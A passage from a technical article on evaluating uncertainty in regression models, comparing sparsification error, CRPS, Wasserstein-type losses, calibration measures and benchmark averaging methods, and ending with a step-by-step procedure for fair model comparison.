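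A model can also have a good sparsification curve even if it often misses one of two valid answers. Tang, Damaraju and Zickler (2026), in *Do Deep Stereo Models Learn Shape Priors?*, trained a stereo model that generates random samples of a scene's disparity together with a map of the boundaries between objects. They used the median of ten samples as the disparity prediction and their standard deviation as the uncertainty. Keeping only the most certain half of the pixels reduced the mean error from 0.146 to 0.008 pixels, close to the oracle's 0.005.

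They also tested scenes in which two overlapping shapes have the same colour and depth, so either could be in front. Among 50 samples per scene, both valid boundary maps appeared in 56% of scenes at best, and in only 15% when one shape almost completely covered the other. The sparsification test couldn't have detected this failure because it used only disparity, which is the same whichever shape is in front.

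### Why single labels can teach overconfidence

Most data sets give one true value per input, even where several are possible. Some losses, such as the Wasserstein loss, then train a network to leave out the alternatives. The Wasserstein loss is popular for networks that divide the range into bins because, unlike the usual classification loss, it penalises a distant bin more than a neighbouring one.

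The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least total cost of moving the probability of one to match the other, where the cost is the amount of probability moved times the distance. If the target is a single label y, all the probability has to move to y, so the loss is simply the average distance from a draw to the label:

W₁(F, y) = E|X − y|

This is the distance form of the CRPS without the subtracted term for spread. The omission makes the loss improper. Take the earlier example of a disparity that is 20 pixels with probability 0.7 and 80 pixels with probability 0.3. The two losses are, on average:

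| Prediction | Expected Wasserstein loss | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| The true distribution | 25.2 | 12.6 |
| 20 pixels with certainty | 18.0 | 18.0 |

On average, the Wasserstein loss is lower for the overconfident prediction, while the CRPS is lower for the true distribution. In general, the expected Wasserstein loss is lowest when all the probability is at a median of the true distribution.

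*Using proper divergence functions to evaluate climate models* (Thorarinsdottir, Gneiting and Gissibl, 2013) gives a similar example with a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. For single observations, a prediction of 0.5 has an expected distance of 1/4, compared with 1/3 for the true distribution. Comparing the prediction with several observations at once helps only slowly. In the paper's simulations, k evenly spaced points still score better than the true distribution for every sample size k up to 25.

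Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues (2017), in *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients*, proved that the problem exists at any fixed sample size. For each size, there is a random quantity whose best prediction under the sampled Wasserstein loss has no uncertainty. They recommend the Cramér distance, ∫ (F − G)² dx, whose gradients are correct on average even when the target is a sample. When the target is a single observation, this distance is the CRPS. When they trained networks to predict a song's year from 90 audio features, the Cramér distance gave lower test errors than the Wasserstein loss, even when they measured the error with the Wasserstein loss.

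### Images with two lines

*Hinge-Wasserstein* (Xiong, Jonnarth and colleagues, 2023) modifies the Wasserstein loss to reduce its penalty for secondary peaks. It subtracts a small amount, the hinge, from the probability in every bin, sets negative results to zero, and rescales the rest to sum to one before calculating the Wasserstein distance to the label. Probabilities below the hinge add nothing to the loss, so training no longer pushes the network to remove weak secondary peaks.

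The hinge allows other answers but doesn't reward the network for giving them the right probabilities. Xiong and colleagues offer a proof that the plain loss is strictly proper, but they show only that the distance to the true distribution is zero when the prediction matches it. The proof doesn't cover training on single labels, where the disparity example is a counterexample.

The loss was tested on noisy artificial images of lines. A network predicted the slope and offset of a line, each as probabilities over 100 bins. The training set had 2,000 images with one line and 2,000 with two. In the two-line images, only one line, chosen at random, was labelled. For comparison, one network was trained with both lines labelled. The results below are for 500 test images with two lines.

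| Training | Accuracy (higher is better) | AUSE, slope | AUSE, offset | CRPS, slope | CRPS, offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both lines labelled, no hinge | 46.9 | 19.9 | 19.5 | 4.71 | 5.20 |
| One label, no hinge | 46.4 | 90.5 | 69.7 | 8.72 | 9.42 |
| One label, hinge 0.005 | 48.5 | 70.2 | 53.3 | 8.02 | 8.42 |
| One label, hinge 0.01 | 49.0 | 63.5 | 52.5 | 6.80 | 7.04 |
| One label, hinge 0.015 | 39.8 | 22.0 | 28.4 | 9.52 | 9.27 |

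Xiong and colleagues knew both lines, so they modified the CRPS by replacing the step function at a single outcome with the true cumulative distribution function, which rises by 0.5 at each line. The modified score is the Cramér distance to the truth, or the part of the expected CRPS that comes from the model's own errors. A perfect model scores 0, whereas its expected score under the usual CRPS would be positive. A model that predicts only one of two lines a distance d apart scores 0.25d.

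Among the networks trained on single labels, the one with the largest hinge had by far the best AUSE, almost as good as training with both labels. But it also had the lowest accuracy and the worst CRPS for the slope. Its CRPS for the offset was slightly better than with no hinge but much worse than with a hinge of 0.01. Choosing by AUSE would therefore favor the largest hinge, even though a hinge of 0.01 gave the best CRPS and accuracy of these networks.

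The hinge of 0.015 does damage because a network that spreads its probability evenly over 100 bins puts only 0.01 in each, less than the hinge, so nothing remains to train on. Xiong and colleagues note that few bins exceed a large hinge at the start of training. The good AUSE at this setting also depended on smoothing the labels, which spreads each one over neighbouring bins. Without smoothing, the same hinge gave the worst AUSE of all (69.4 for the slope) and accuracy fell to 21.5.

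With plain Wasserstein training on two equally likely lines, every distribution between the two values has the same expected loss, whether it has both peaks, one peak or a single value in the middle. The loss therefore does not favour keeping the second peak, and if the network memorises which line has the label, it can lower its training loss by dropping the peak at the other line.

Xiong and colleagues say the measures disagree because the CRPS also requires sharpness. They consider the AUSE closer to the most common use of uncertainty, detecting bad predictions. This argument is reasonable if a person will check the flagged images, but it doesn't apply to a system that needs the positions of both lines.

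They then trained on about 100,000 photographs with labelled horizons. With no hinge, the AUSE was 100 for the slope and 154 for the offset. These values are multiplied by 100, and a random order gives at most 100 on average, so the network's ranking of its offset errors was worse than chance. A hinge of 0.02 reduced the two values to 27 and 31, while accuracy fell only from 64.4 to 62.7.

Xiong and colleagues left out the CRPS for the photographs because they had no two-peaked ground truth to compare with. Their version of the CRPS needs one, but the ordinary CRPS needs only the labelled horizon, and could have shown whether the large hinge had damaged the distributions for the photographs too.

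### Variance, entropy or peak height?

Xiong and colleagues had to choose a scalar uncertainty for their binned distributions. They compared variance, entropy and the inverse of the highest bin's probability, which is large when the highest peak is low. The main text of their paper reports that entropy gives the best AUSE, but the supplement names variance, and its numbers agree. On a stereo disparity task, variance had the lowest AUSE at all seven hinge values they tried. Three of them are:

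| Hinge | AUSE with entropy | AUSE with inverse peak height | AUSE with variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.8 | 20.0 | 16.1 |
| 0.0075 | 15.9 | 17.4 | 14.9 |
| 0.015 | 17.3 | 19.4 | 15.3 |

Without a hinge, switching from entropy to variance lowered the AUSE by 1.7, almost as much as the best hinge did with entropy (1.9). If one model uses entropy and another uses variance, the difference in their AUSE could therefore come mostly from that choice.

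Variance isn't always the better choice because, as Xiong and colleagues point out, a weak peak far from the main one can dominate the variance. Suppose one pixel has a main peak with probability 0.95 and a second peak, 60 pixels away, with probability 0.05. Another pixel has two equal peaks 10 pixels apart. All the peaks are Gaussians with a standard deviation of 1 pixel.

| Quantity | Weak, distant second peak | Two equal, close peaks |
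|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation (pixels) | 13.1 | 5.1 |
| Entropy | 1.62 | 2.11 |
| Inverse of the highest density (pixels) | 2.6 | 5.0 |
| Length of the smallest 90% set (pixels) | 3.9 | 6.6 |
| Expected absolute error of the mean (pixels) | 5.7 | 5.0 |
| Expected absolute error of the highest peak (pixels) | 3.8 | 5.4 |

If the model reports the mean, the first pixel has the larger expected error, and the standard deviation ranks the two pixels correctly. If it reports the highest peak, the second pixel has the larger expected error, and the other three measures rank them correctly. With squared errors, however, the distant peak adds so much to the expected error that the standard deviation ranks the pixels correctly for both point predictions.

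Users who have the full distribution can calculate the expected absolute error of the reported value and sort predictions by that instead of these indirect measures. This order is the best possible if the distribution is correct.

Variance can also assign the same uncertainty to distributions with very different shapes. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) compares points spread evenly around a circle with points concentrated in two small patches on opposite sides. Both distributions have the same mean and total variance, but the second has lower entropy because its points occupy only a small part of the circle.

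For models that report the highest peak, Goring, Paoletti and colleagues (2026) propose in *On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions* measuring uncertainty by the size of the smallest region, in separate pieces if necessary, that holds a given share of the probability. Their second version averages this size over all shares from 0 to 1, so there is no need to pick one. They argue that the usual method of deriving uncertainty from a loss doesn't work here, because no loss function has the highest peak as its best answer for every distribution.

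They tested the idea on artificial data with Gaussian, skewed and two-peaked noise, using an ensemble of ten networks that could each represent three peaks. They kept only the most certain predictions, as in a sparsification plot. The averaged version ranked the predictions better than variance or entropy on all three kinds of data. The version with a single fixed share beat variance on the two-peaked data and did no worse than the alternatives on the other two.

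These results don't apply directly to the AUSE, because Goring and colleagues measured errors differently. Their loss is the logarithm of the true density at its highest peak minus the logarithm of the true density at the reported value. Reporting the slightly lower of two peaks gives a loss near zero, however far apart the peaks are, but it can produce a very large absolute error. Like entropy, region size doesn't change when two separate peaks move further apart, so it would also leave the four cases at the start tied.

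## How should models be compared with the two measures?

The ranking of two models can depend on the measure and on how its scores are averaged. Several large comparisons from 2026 contain examples of both.

### The same models ranked on three measures

*ScoringBench* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) compared 51 models on 101 regression data sets. Many of the models were tabular foundation models, which are pretrained networks that take a table of labelled examples as input and predict outcomes for new rows without further training. The study split each data set into five parts and used each part once as the test set, with at most 2,400 rows for training and 600 for testing. It averaged each model's five scores, ranked the models within each data set, and averaged the ranks over all the data sets.

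The table gives mean ranks for some of the models, where lower is better. The 90% interval score is the width of a model's central 90% interval plus 20 times the distance by which the outcome misses it.

| Model | Root-mean-square error (RMSE) | CRPS | 90% interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE Tabular | 8.6 | 8.7 | 8.6 |
| TabPFN v3 | 9.9 | 8.7 | 10.3 |
| TabICLv2 | 15.9 | 14.1 | 12.6 |
| TabPFN v2.6 | 18.1 | 22.9 | 22.8 |
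| RealTabPFN v2.5 | 19.3 | 18.2 | 17.8 |
| TabICLv2 with conformal distributions | 23.2 | 32.0 | 33.7 |

EXAONE Tabular and TabPFN v3 took the top two places on RMSE, CRPS and sparsification error, but the order below them differed between measures. TabPFN v2.6 ranked ahead of RealTabPFN v2.5 on RMSE and behind it on the other two.

That reversal could be due to chance. The benchmark uses the Nemenyi test, which counts a difference between two mean ranks as significant only if it exceeds a threshold, roughly 8 ranks for 51 models and 101 data sets. TabPFN v2.6 led by 1.2 ranks on RMSE and trailed by 4.7 on the CRPS, so neither gap is significant. No model in the benchmark is significantly better than another model on one of these three measures and significantly worse than it on a different one. The threshold is high because the test limits false positives across all 1,275 pairs of models.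 Someone who had planned in advance to compare only these two models could use a more sensitive test.

The last row of the table is stronger evidence that the choice of measure matters. There, the conformal method used TabICLv2's errors on held-out data to build new predictive distributions around its predictions. The model fell 7 ranks on RMSE, 18 on the CRPS and 21 on the interval score, so a comparison based on RMSE alone would have missed most of the decline.

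### Training on one score and testing on another

The benchmark also includes 20 versions of RealTabPFN v2.5 that were fine-tuned on different scores. One of these is the continuous ranked logarithmic score (CRLS). Like the CRPS, it adds up a penalty for the yes-or-no question at every threshold, but the penalty is logarithmic instead of squared. The mean ranks were:

| Fine-tuned on | RMSE | CRPS | 90% interval score |
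|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.3 | 18.2 | 17.8 |
| Squared error | 14.1 | 14.8 | 15.9 |
| CRPS | 15.8 | 12.7 | 13.7 |
| 90% interval score | 20.2 | 19.7 | 15.5 |
| CRLS | 12.6 | 11.1 | 10.7 |

Fine-tuning on the interval score improved the rank on that score but slightly worsened the ranks on the other two measures. The version trained on the CRLS ranked best on all three measures, even though other versions had been trained on those measures directly. Most of these gaps are again smaller than the critical difference.

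Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026) studied this mismatch in *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, using a family of scores that raise the distances in the CRPS formula to a power β. A β of 1 gives the CRPS, and larger values give large errors more weight. The model version trained with β = 0.5 was among the best at every β tested, while other versions often beat those trained with a larger β on the score those had been trained on. Training on squared error lowered the RMSE by only about 1% on average. The researchers suggest that the length of training and the model's capacity may play a part, but they don't establish the cause. In practice, the training score is a setting to tune, whereas the test score should depend on how people will use the predictions.

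The paper also gives an example of how the weight on large errors determines which model scores better. One model is wrong by 0.1 on every input, while another is wrong by 2 on one fifteenth of the inputs and right on the rest. Both predict a single number, so each model's score is the average of its absolute errors raised to the power β, and lower is better. The model with rare large errors scores better if β is below about 0.9. It scores worse on the CRPS (β = 1), with 0.133 against 0.1, and its squared error (β = 2) is about 27 times as large.

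### A good CRPS and good calibration

Zhao and colleagues tested seven tabular foundation models that output distributions, along with five older methods, on their 81 regression data sets. Their calibration measure is the largest gap between the distribution of the values of F at the outcomes and the uniform distribution that a calibrated model would produce. The table gives the seven models' mean ranks on the CRPS and on this measure, as well as the median CRPS after division by the standard deviation of the training outcomes.

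| Model | Mean rank, CRPS | Median normalised CRPS | Mean rank, calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv3.5 | 2.33 | 0.134 | 4.37 |
| Causilo | 3.21 | 0.143 | 3.32 |
| TabPFNv3 | 3.46 | 0.135 | 4.54 |
| TabPFNv2.5 | 4.16 | 0.144 | 4.36 |
| TabDPT1.3 | 4.77 | 0.148 | 5.49 |
| TabPFNv2 | 5.30 | 0.152 | 4.79 |
| TabICLv2 | 5.65 | 0.145 | 3.49 |

TabPFNv3.5 had the best CRPS and Causilo the best calibration. TabICLv2 came last of the seven models on the CRPS but second on calibration, probably because the CRPS depends on accuracy and the calibration measure doesn't. Its point predictions also had the worst mean rank of the seven. LimiX-2, the most accurate model, isn't in the table because it outputs only a point prediction, but its CRPS could still have been reported, since it would equal its mean absolute error.

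Zhao and colleagues also varied how many predictions each model averages internally. Increasing the number from 1 to 32 improved the median normalised CRPS of all seven models but the calibration of only three. A lower CRPS after such a change is therefore weak evidence that the predicted probabilities have become more reliable.

Neither benchmark includes the AUSE. ScoringBench reports dispersion, which measures how much a model's predicted standard deviation varies between cases. But dispersion doesn't take the outcomes into account, so a model that predicts small standard deviations for hard cases and large ones for easy cases can have the same dispersion as a model that does the reverse.

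### AUSE beside calibration and the log score

In their molecular energy study, Tolloso and colleagues trained networks on the log score and evaluated them with the AUSE and a calibration measure. Pretraining improved the AUSE on all four test sets. Calibration improved slightly on familiar and unseen molecules but became much worse on high-energy arrangements. Tolloso and colleagues conclude that ranking and calibration must be assessed separately.

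The best time to stop training also depends on the measure. Tolloso and colleagues kept the version of each network with the best log score on validation data. For the pretrained networks, this was the version after only one to three of the 100 rounds of fine-tuning. With further training, the AUSE improved and then levelled off, while the predicted variances became far too small. Choosing the stopping point by AUSE would probably have led to longer training and a much more overconfident model.

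Their calibration measure, the expected normalized calibration error (ENCE), sorts the cases into 15 groups by predicted variance. For each group, it divides the gap between the mean predicted variance and the mean squared error by the mean predicted variance. A group contributes 0.9 if its variances are ten times too large and 9 if they are ten times too small. The ENCE therefore penalises overconfidence much more heavily than underconfidence, and other calibration measures weight the two differently. When Wibbeke and colleagues applied many calibration measures to the same recalibrated models, the measures often gave conflicting results, sometimes even on whether recalibration had helped. They found the ENCE to be among the most dependable. Researchers who report a single calibration measure should therefore explain why they chose it, and ideally choose it before seeing the results.

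### Combining data sets with different units

Mixed units make a raw average of CRPS values meaningless, and they can also distort summary statistics. ScoringBench reports an effect size that divides the difference between two models' median scores by the typical variation in the scores. Landsgesell and colleagues acknowledge that they calculated it from the raw scores, so most of that variation comes from differences between data sets, including their units. One version of the tree-based model CatBoost has a mean CRPS rank of 40.9, compared with 8.7 for the leader, and a median CRPS 25% higher, yet ScoringBench labels the difference "negligible". Such labels are therefore not good evidence that the models perform almost equally well.

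Ranking models within each data set removes the units, but it discards the size of the differences and makes each model's rank depend on which other models are included. The 20 fine-tuned versions of RealTabPFN v2.5 make up 39% of the models in ScoringBench. If they all have nearly the same score on a data set, a model slightly worse than all 20 ranks 21 places below a model slightly better than all 20.

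Different summaries of the same scores can also rank models differently. In Zhao and colleagues' results, Causilo is ahead of TabPFNv3 by mean rank but behind it by median normalised CRPS. TabICLv2 is last by mean rank and fifth by the median.

Dividing each data set's score by that of a reference model also removes the units. But averaging these ratios arithmetically can let the choice of reference decide which model wins. Suppose model A has a mean CRPS of 1 m on one data set and 2 weeks on another, while model B has 2 m and 1 week. With A as the reference, A averages 1 and B averages (2 + 0.5)/2 = 1.25, so A wins. With B as the reference, the two averages are swapped and B wins.

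The geometric mean, the n-th root of the product of n numbers, avoids this problem. It is 1 for both models in the example, whichever model is the reference. Changing the reference or the unit multiplies every model's geometric mean by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same.

### Geometric means of single scores

The geometric mean of CRPS across data sets is reliable only if each value in it is already an average over many cases. Apart from chance, the true distribution has the lowest average CRPS on each data set, and the geometric mean falls whenever one of these averages falls. With large test sets, the true distribution therefore also has the lowest geometric mean.

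If the geometric mean is taken over single cases, the result is no longer proper. Suppose the pixel on the chair's edge shows the chair with probability 0.6 and the wall, 4 m further away, with probability 0.4. The table compares the correct prediction with a very overconfident one over many such pixels:

| Predicted probability of the chair | Ordinary mean of the CRPS | Geometric mean of the CRPS |
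|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.96 m | 0.89 m |
| 0.999 | 1.60 m | 0.001 m |

When the overconfident prediction is right, its CRPS is almost zero, which pulls the geometric mean down. If a model predicts the chair with certainty and is right even once, its geometric mean is exactly zero, however often it is wrong. The problem is milder for Gaussian predictions but doesn't disappear. If the outcomes come from a standard Gaussian, a prediction with half the correct spread has a geometric mean of 0.43, compared with 0.47 for the correct distribution.

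Data sets with only a few test cases fall between these extremes, because an average of two or three scores can also be close to zero by chance. Readers of a benchmark that reports a geometric mean of the CRPS therefore need to know what was averaged first, and over how many cases. Tolloso and colleagues use geometric means in the safer way, first calculating RMSE and calibration error from thousands of cases in each of five data splits.

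### When a few cases decide the result

An ordinary mean has the opposite weakness, since a few very bad scores can dominate it. Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, trained language models to predict numbers, including the peak memory use of Python programs from their source code. Before training on the task, their 4-billion-parameter model had a mean absolute error of 346 gigabytes. A larger model, also not trained on the task, had an error of 11 megabytes. The rank correlations between predicted and actual memory use were much closer, at 0.27 and 0.38. The 346-gigabyte error probably comes from a few absurd predictions, since one prediction of 346 terabytes among the 1,000 test programs would be enough to produce it.

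Reporting results both with and without the worst cases shows whether the ranking of the models depends on a few cases. Suppose model A has a CRPS of 0.10 m on 98% of cases and 6 m on the rest, while model B has 0.12 m and 2 m. B has the lower mean CRPS on the full test set, at 0.16 m against 0.22 m, but A has the lower mean if the worst 2% are left out.

However, the trimmed score shouldn't be used to choose the best model, because it isn't proper. Suppose a shift between two images is 20 pixels with probability 0.98 and 80 pixels with probability 0.02. The correct prediction has a mean CRPS of 1.18 pixels, and a model that leaves out the smaller peak has 1.20. Removing the worst 2% of cases lowers these scores to 0.024 and zero, so the wrong model ranks first, because the removed cases are the 80-pixel shifts it failed to predict. Cases should be excluded only for a reason that doesn't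 depend on the models' scores, such as a faulty sensor.

### Few samples per forecast

Park and colleagues used the CRPS as a training reward. For each input, the model gives 12 answers, and each is rewarded according to how much the set's CRPS would worsen without it. On the memory task, this raised the rank correlation to 0.96, compared with 0.92 for a model whose reward was based on the squared error of each answer separately. The mean absolute error changed much less, from 29.8 to 29.1 kilobytes.

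With so few answers, the choice of CRPS estimator matters. In the paper's example, the answers are 3, 4 and 8 and the correct value is 5. The plain estimator, which the paper uses, gives 4 and 8 a reward of 0.36 each and 3 a reward of 0.11. The fair estimator would give 8 a reward of 0.67 and 3 and 4 a penalty of 0.33 each.

The plain estimator's upward bias also affects comparisons between finished models. For a correct predictive distribution, the bias averages 8% with 12 samples and 3% with 32. A difference of a few percent between two models therefore means little if they were scored with different numbers of samples, unless the comparison uses the fair estimator.

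### Skill scores

A mean CRPS of 0.56 is hard to judge without something to compare it with. A skill score expresses it as an improvement over a reference forecast:

Skill = 1 − (mean CRPS of the model) / (mean CRPS of the reference)

Skill is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one no better than the reference. In the simulated weather discussed earlier, the forecaster who knew each day's centre and the correct spread has a skill of 0.29 relative to the climate average (a CRPS of 0.564 against 0.798). Doubling that forecaster's spread reduces the skill to 0.18.

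On a given test set, skill scores rank models in the same order as the mean CRPS, because every model's mean is divided by the same number. The division has to come after the averaging. Dividing the CRPS of each case by the reference's CRPS for that case and then averaging the ratios can favor the wrong probability. For the edge pixel, if the reference gives the chair a probability of 0.9, its CRPS is 0.04 m when the surface is the chair and 3.24 m when it is the wall. The ratio therefore gives errors 81 times as much weight when the surface is the chair as when it is the wall. If the true probability of the chair is 0.6, a model gets the best average ratio by predicting 0.99.

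A skill score also depends on the choice of reference. The distribution of all training outcomes is easy to beat. A stricter reference keeps the model's point predictions and gives every case the same distribution of errors around them, estimated from held-out data. The model can then improve on the reference only by predicting which cases are more uncertain or how the shape of the error distribution changes from case to case.

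On the earlier test set, where half the pixels are easy (noise of 0.1 m) and half are hard (noise of 1 m), this constant-spread baseline has an expected CRPS of 0.356 m if all its centres are correct. The true distributions score 0.310 m, only 13% lower. The baseline's normalised AUSE is about 0.75, the same as for a random order, and using the true spreads lowers it to just under 0.2. Information about which pixels are hard can therefore lower the AUSE a lot but the CRPS only a little.

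### Paired differences and confidence intervals

A comparison also needs an estimate of how much the result could change with different test data. The most useful quantity for this is the paired difference, the CRPS of one model minus that of the other on the same case. Surprising outcomes tend to raise both scores, so taking the difference removes much of this shared variation.

Suppose the outcomes come from a standard Gaussian and the test set has 100 cases. One model predicts the correct distribution and the other has twice the correct spread. The 95% intervals would typically be:

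| Quantity | Mean | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS with the correct spread | 0.564 | 0.485 to 0.643 |
| CRPS with twice the spread | 0.656 | 0.607 to 0.705 |
| Paired difference | 0.092 | 0.062 to 0.122 |

The two models' intervals overlap, but the interval for the paired difference is far from zero. Without pairing, measuring the difference equally precisely would take about ten times as many cases. Zhao and colleagues also compare models using paired differences, not overlapping intervals.

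The usual formula for the standard error assumes that the cases are independent, but neighbouring pixels usually aren't. If the correlation between the CRPS differences of two pixels in the same image averages 0.01, a million pixels from 100 images contain about as much information as 10,000 independent ones. Averaging the differences within each image first and calculating the standard error from the 100 averages solves this problem. ScoringBench averages its five test parts within each data set for the same reason.

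The AUSE isn't an average of separate scores for each case, so it has no paired differences of this kind. It can still be compared by bootstrapping:

1. Draw as many images as the test set contains, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Calculate both models' AUSE on this new set and take the difference.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences form the interval.

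Zhao and colleagues resample whole data sets 10,000 times, keeping all the models' results for each data set together. Their intervals describe how the results might change with other similar data sets, but not with different splits of the data or retrained models. Tolloso and colleagues address that by repeating everything from splitting the data to training five times. With only five repetitions, a 95% interval has to extend 2.8 standard errors on either side of the mean instead of the usual 2.

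### A procedure for comparing models

Many of the contradictory results in the literature come from choices that papers leave open or make after seeing the results. The following steps settle those choices in advance:

1. **Fix the point prediction and the scalar uncertainty.** Use the same kind for every model, for example the median and the expected absolute error around it. If a model's users will receive the highest peak, evaluate the highest peak.
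2. **Report the error of the point prediction** in the outcome's own unit. Without it, a reader can't tell whether a better CRPS comes from accuracy or from the spread.
3. **Report the mean CRPS of the final distribution**, along with the constant-spread baseline. Use an exact formula where there is one, and otherwise the same estimator and number of samples for every model.
4. **Report the normalised AUSE** with the value for a random order of the same errors, since constant spread gives no better order than that. Name the error measure, and say whether the cases were sorted within each image or across the whole data set. If errors grow with the predicted value, as they did in the river forecasts, add the AUSE from sorting by the prediction alone.
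5. **Check calibration** by comparing stated and actual coverage at several levels, such as 50%, 90% and 99%. Repeat the check separately for cases with small and large stated spreads, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the total.
6. **Add a density-based score**, such as the log score, if several peaks are plausible. For models that supply only samples, the coverage and length of 99% prediction sets are an alternative.
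7. **Give intervals for the differences between models**, treating images, rivers or data sets as the independent units where the cases within them are related.

If the measures disagree, as they did for the networks trained with a hinge loss, combining them into one number would only hide the disagreement. The choice should depend on what the uncertainty is for:

| Practical question | Measure |
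|---|---|
| How far off is the reported value? | Mean absolute error or RMSE |
| How good are the probabilities across all thresholds, when larger misses matter more? | CRPS |
| Which predictions should someone check or discard first? | AUSE, compared with a random order |
| Does a stated 90% interval contain 90% of outcomes? | Coverage, together with interval width |
| Can another calculation rely on the stated variances? | Comparison of stated variances with squared errors, in groups |
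| Does the model leave out a possible value or fill the gap between two peaks? | Log score, or coverage and length of 99% sets |
| Which model is better across unrelated data sets? | Ranks within data sets, and the geometric mean of each data set's average CRPS |
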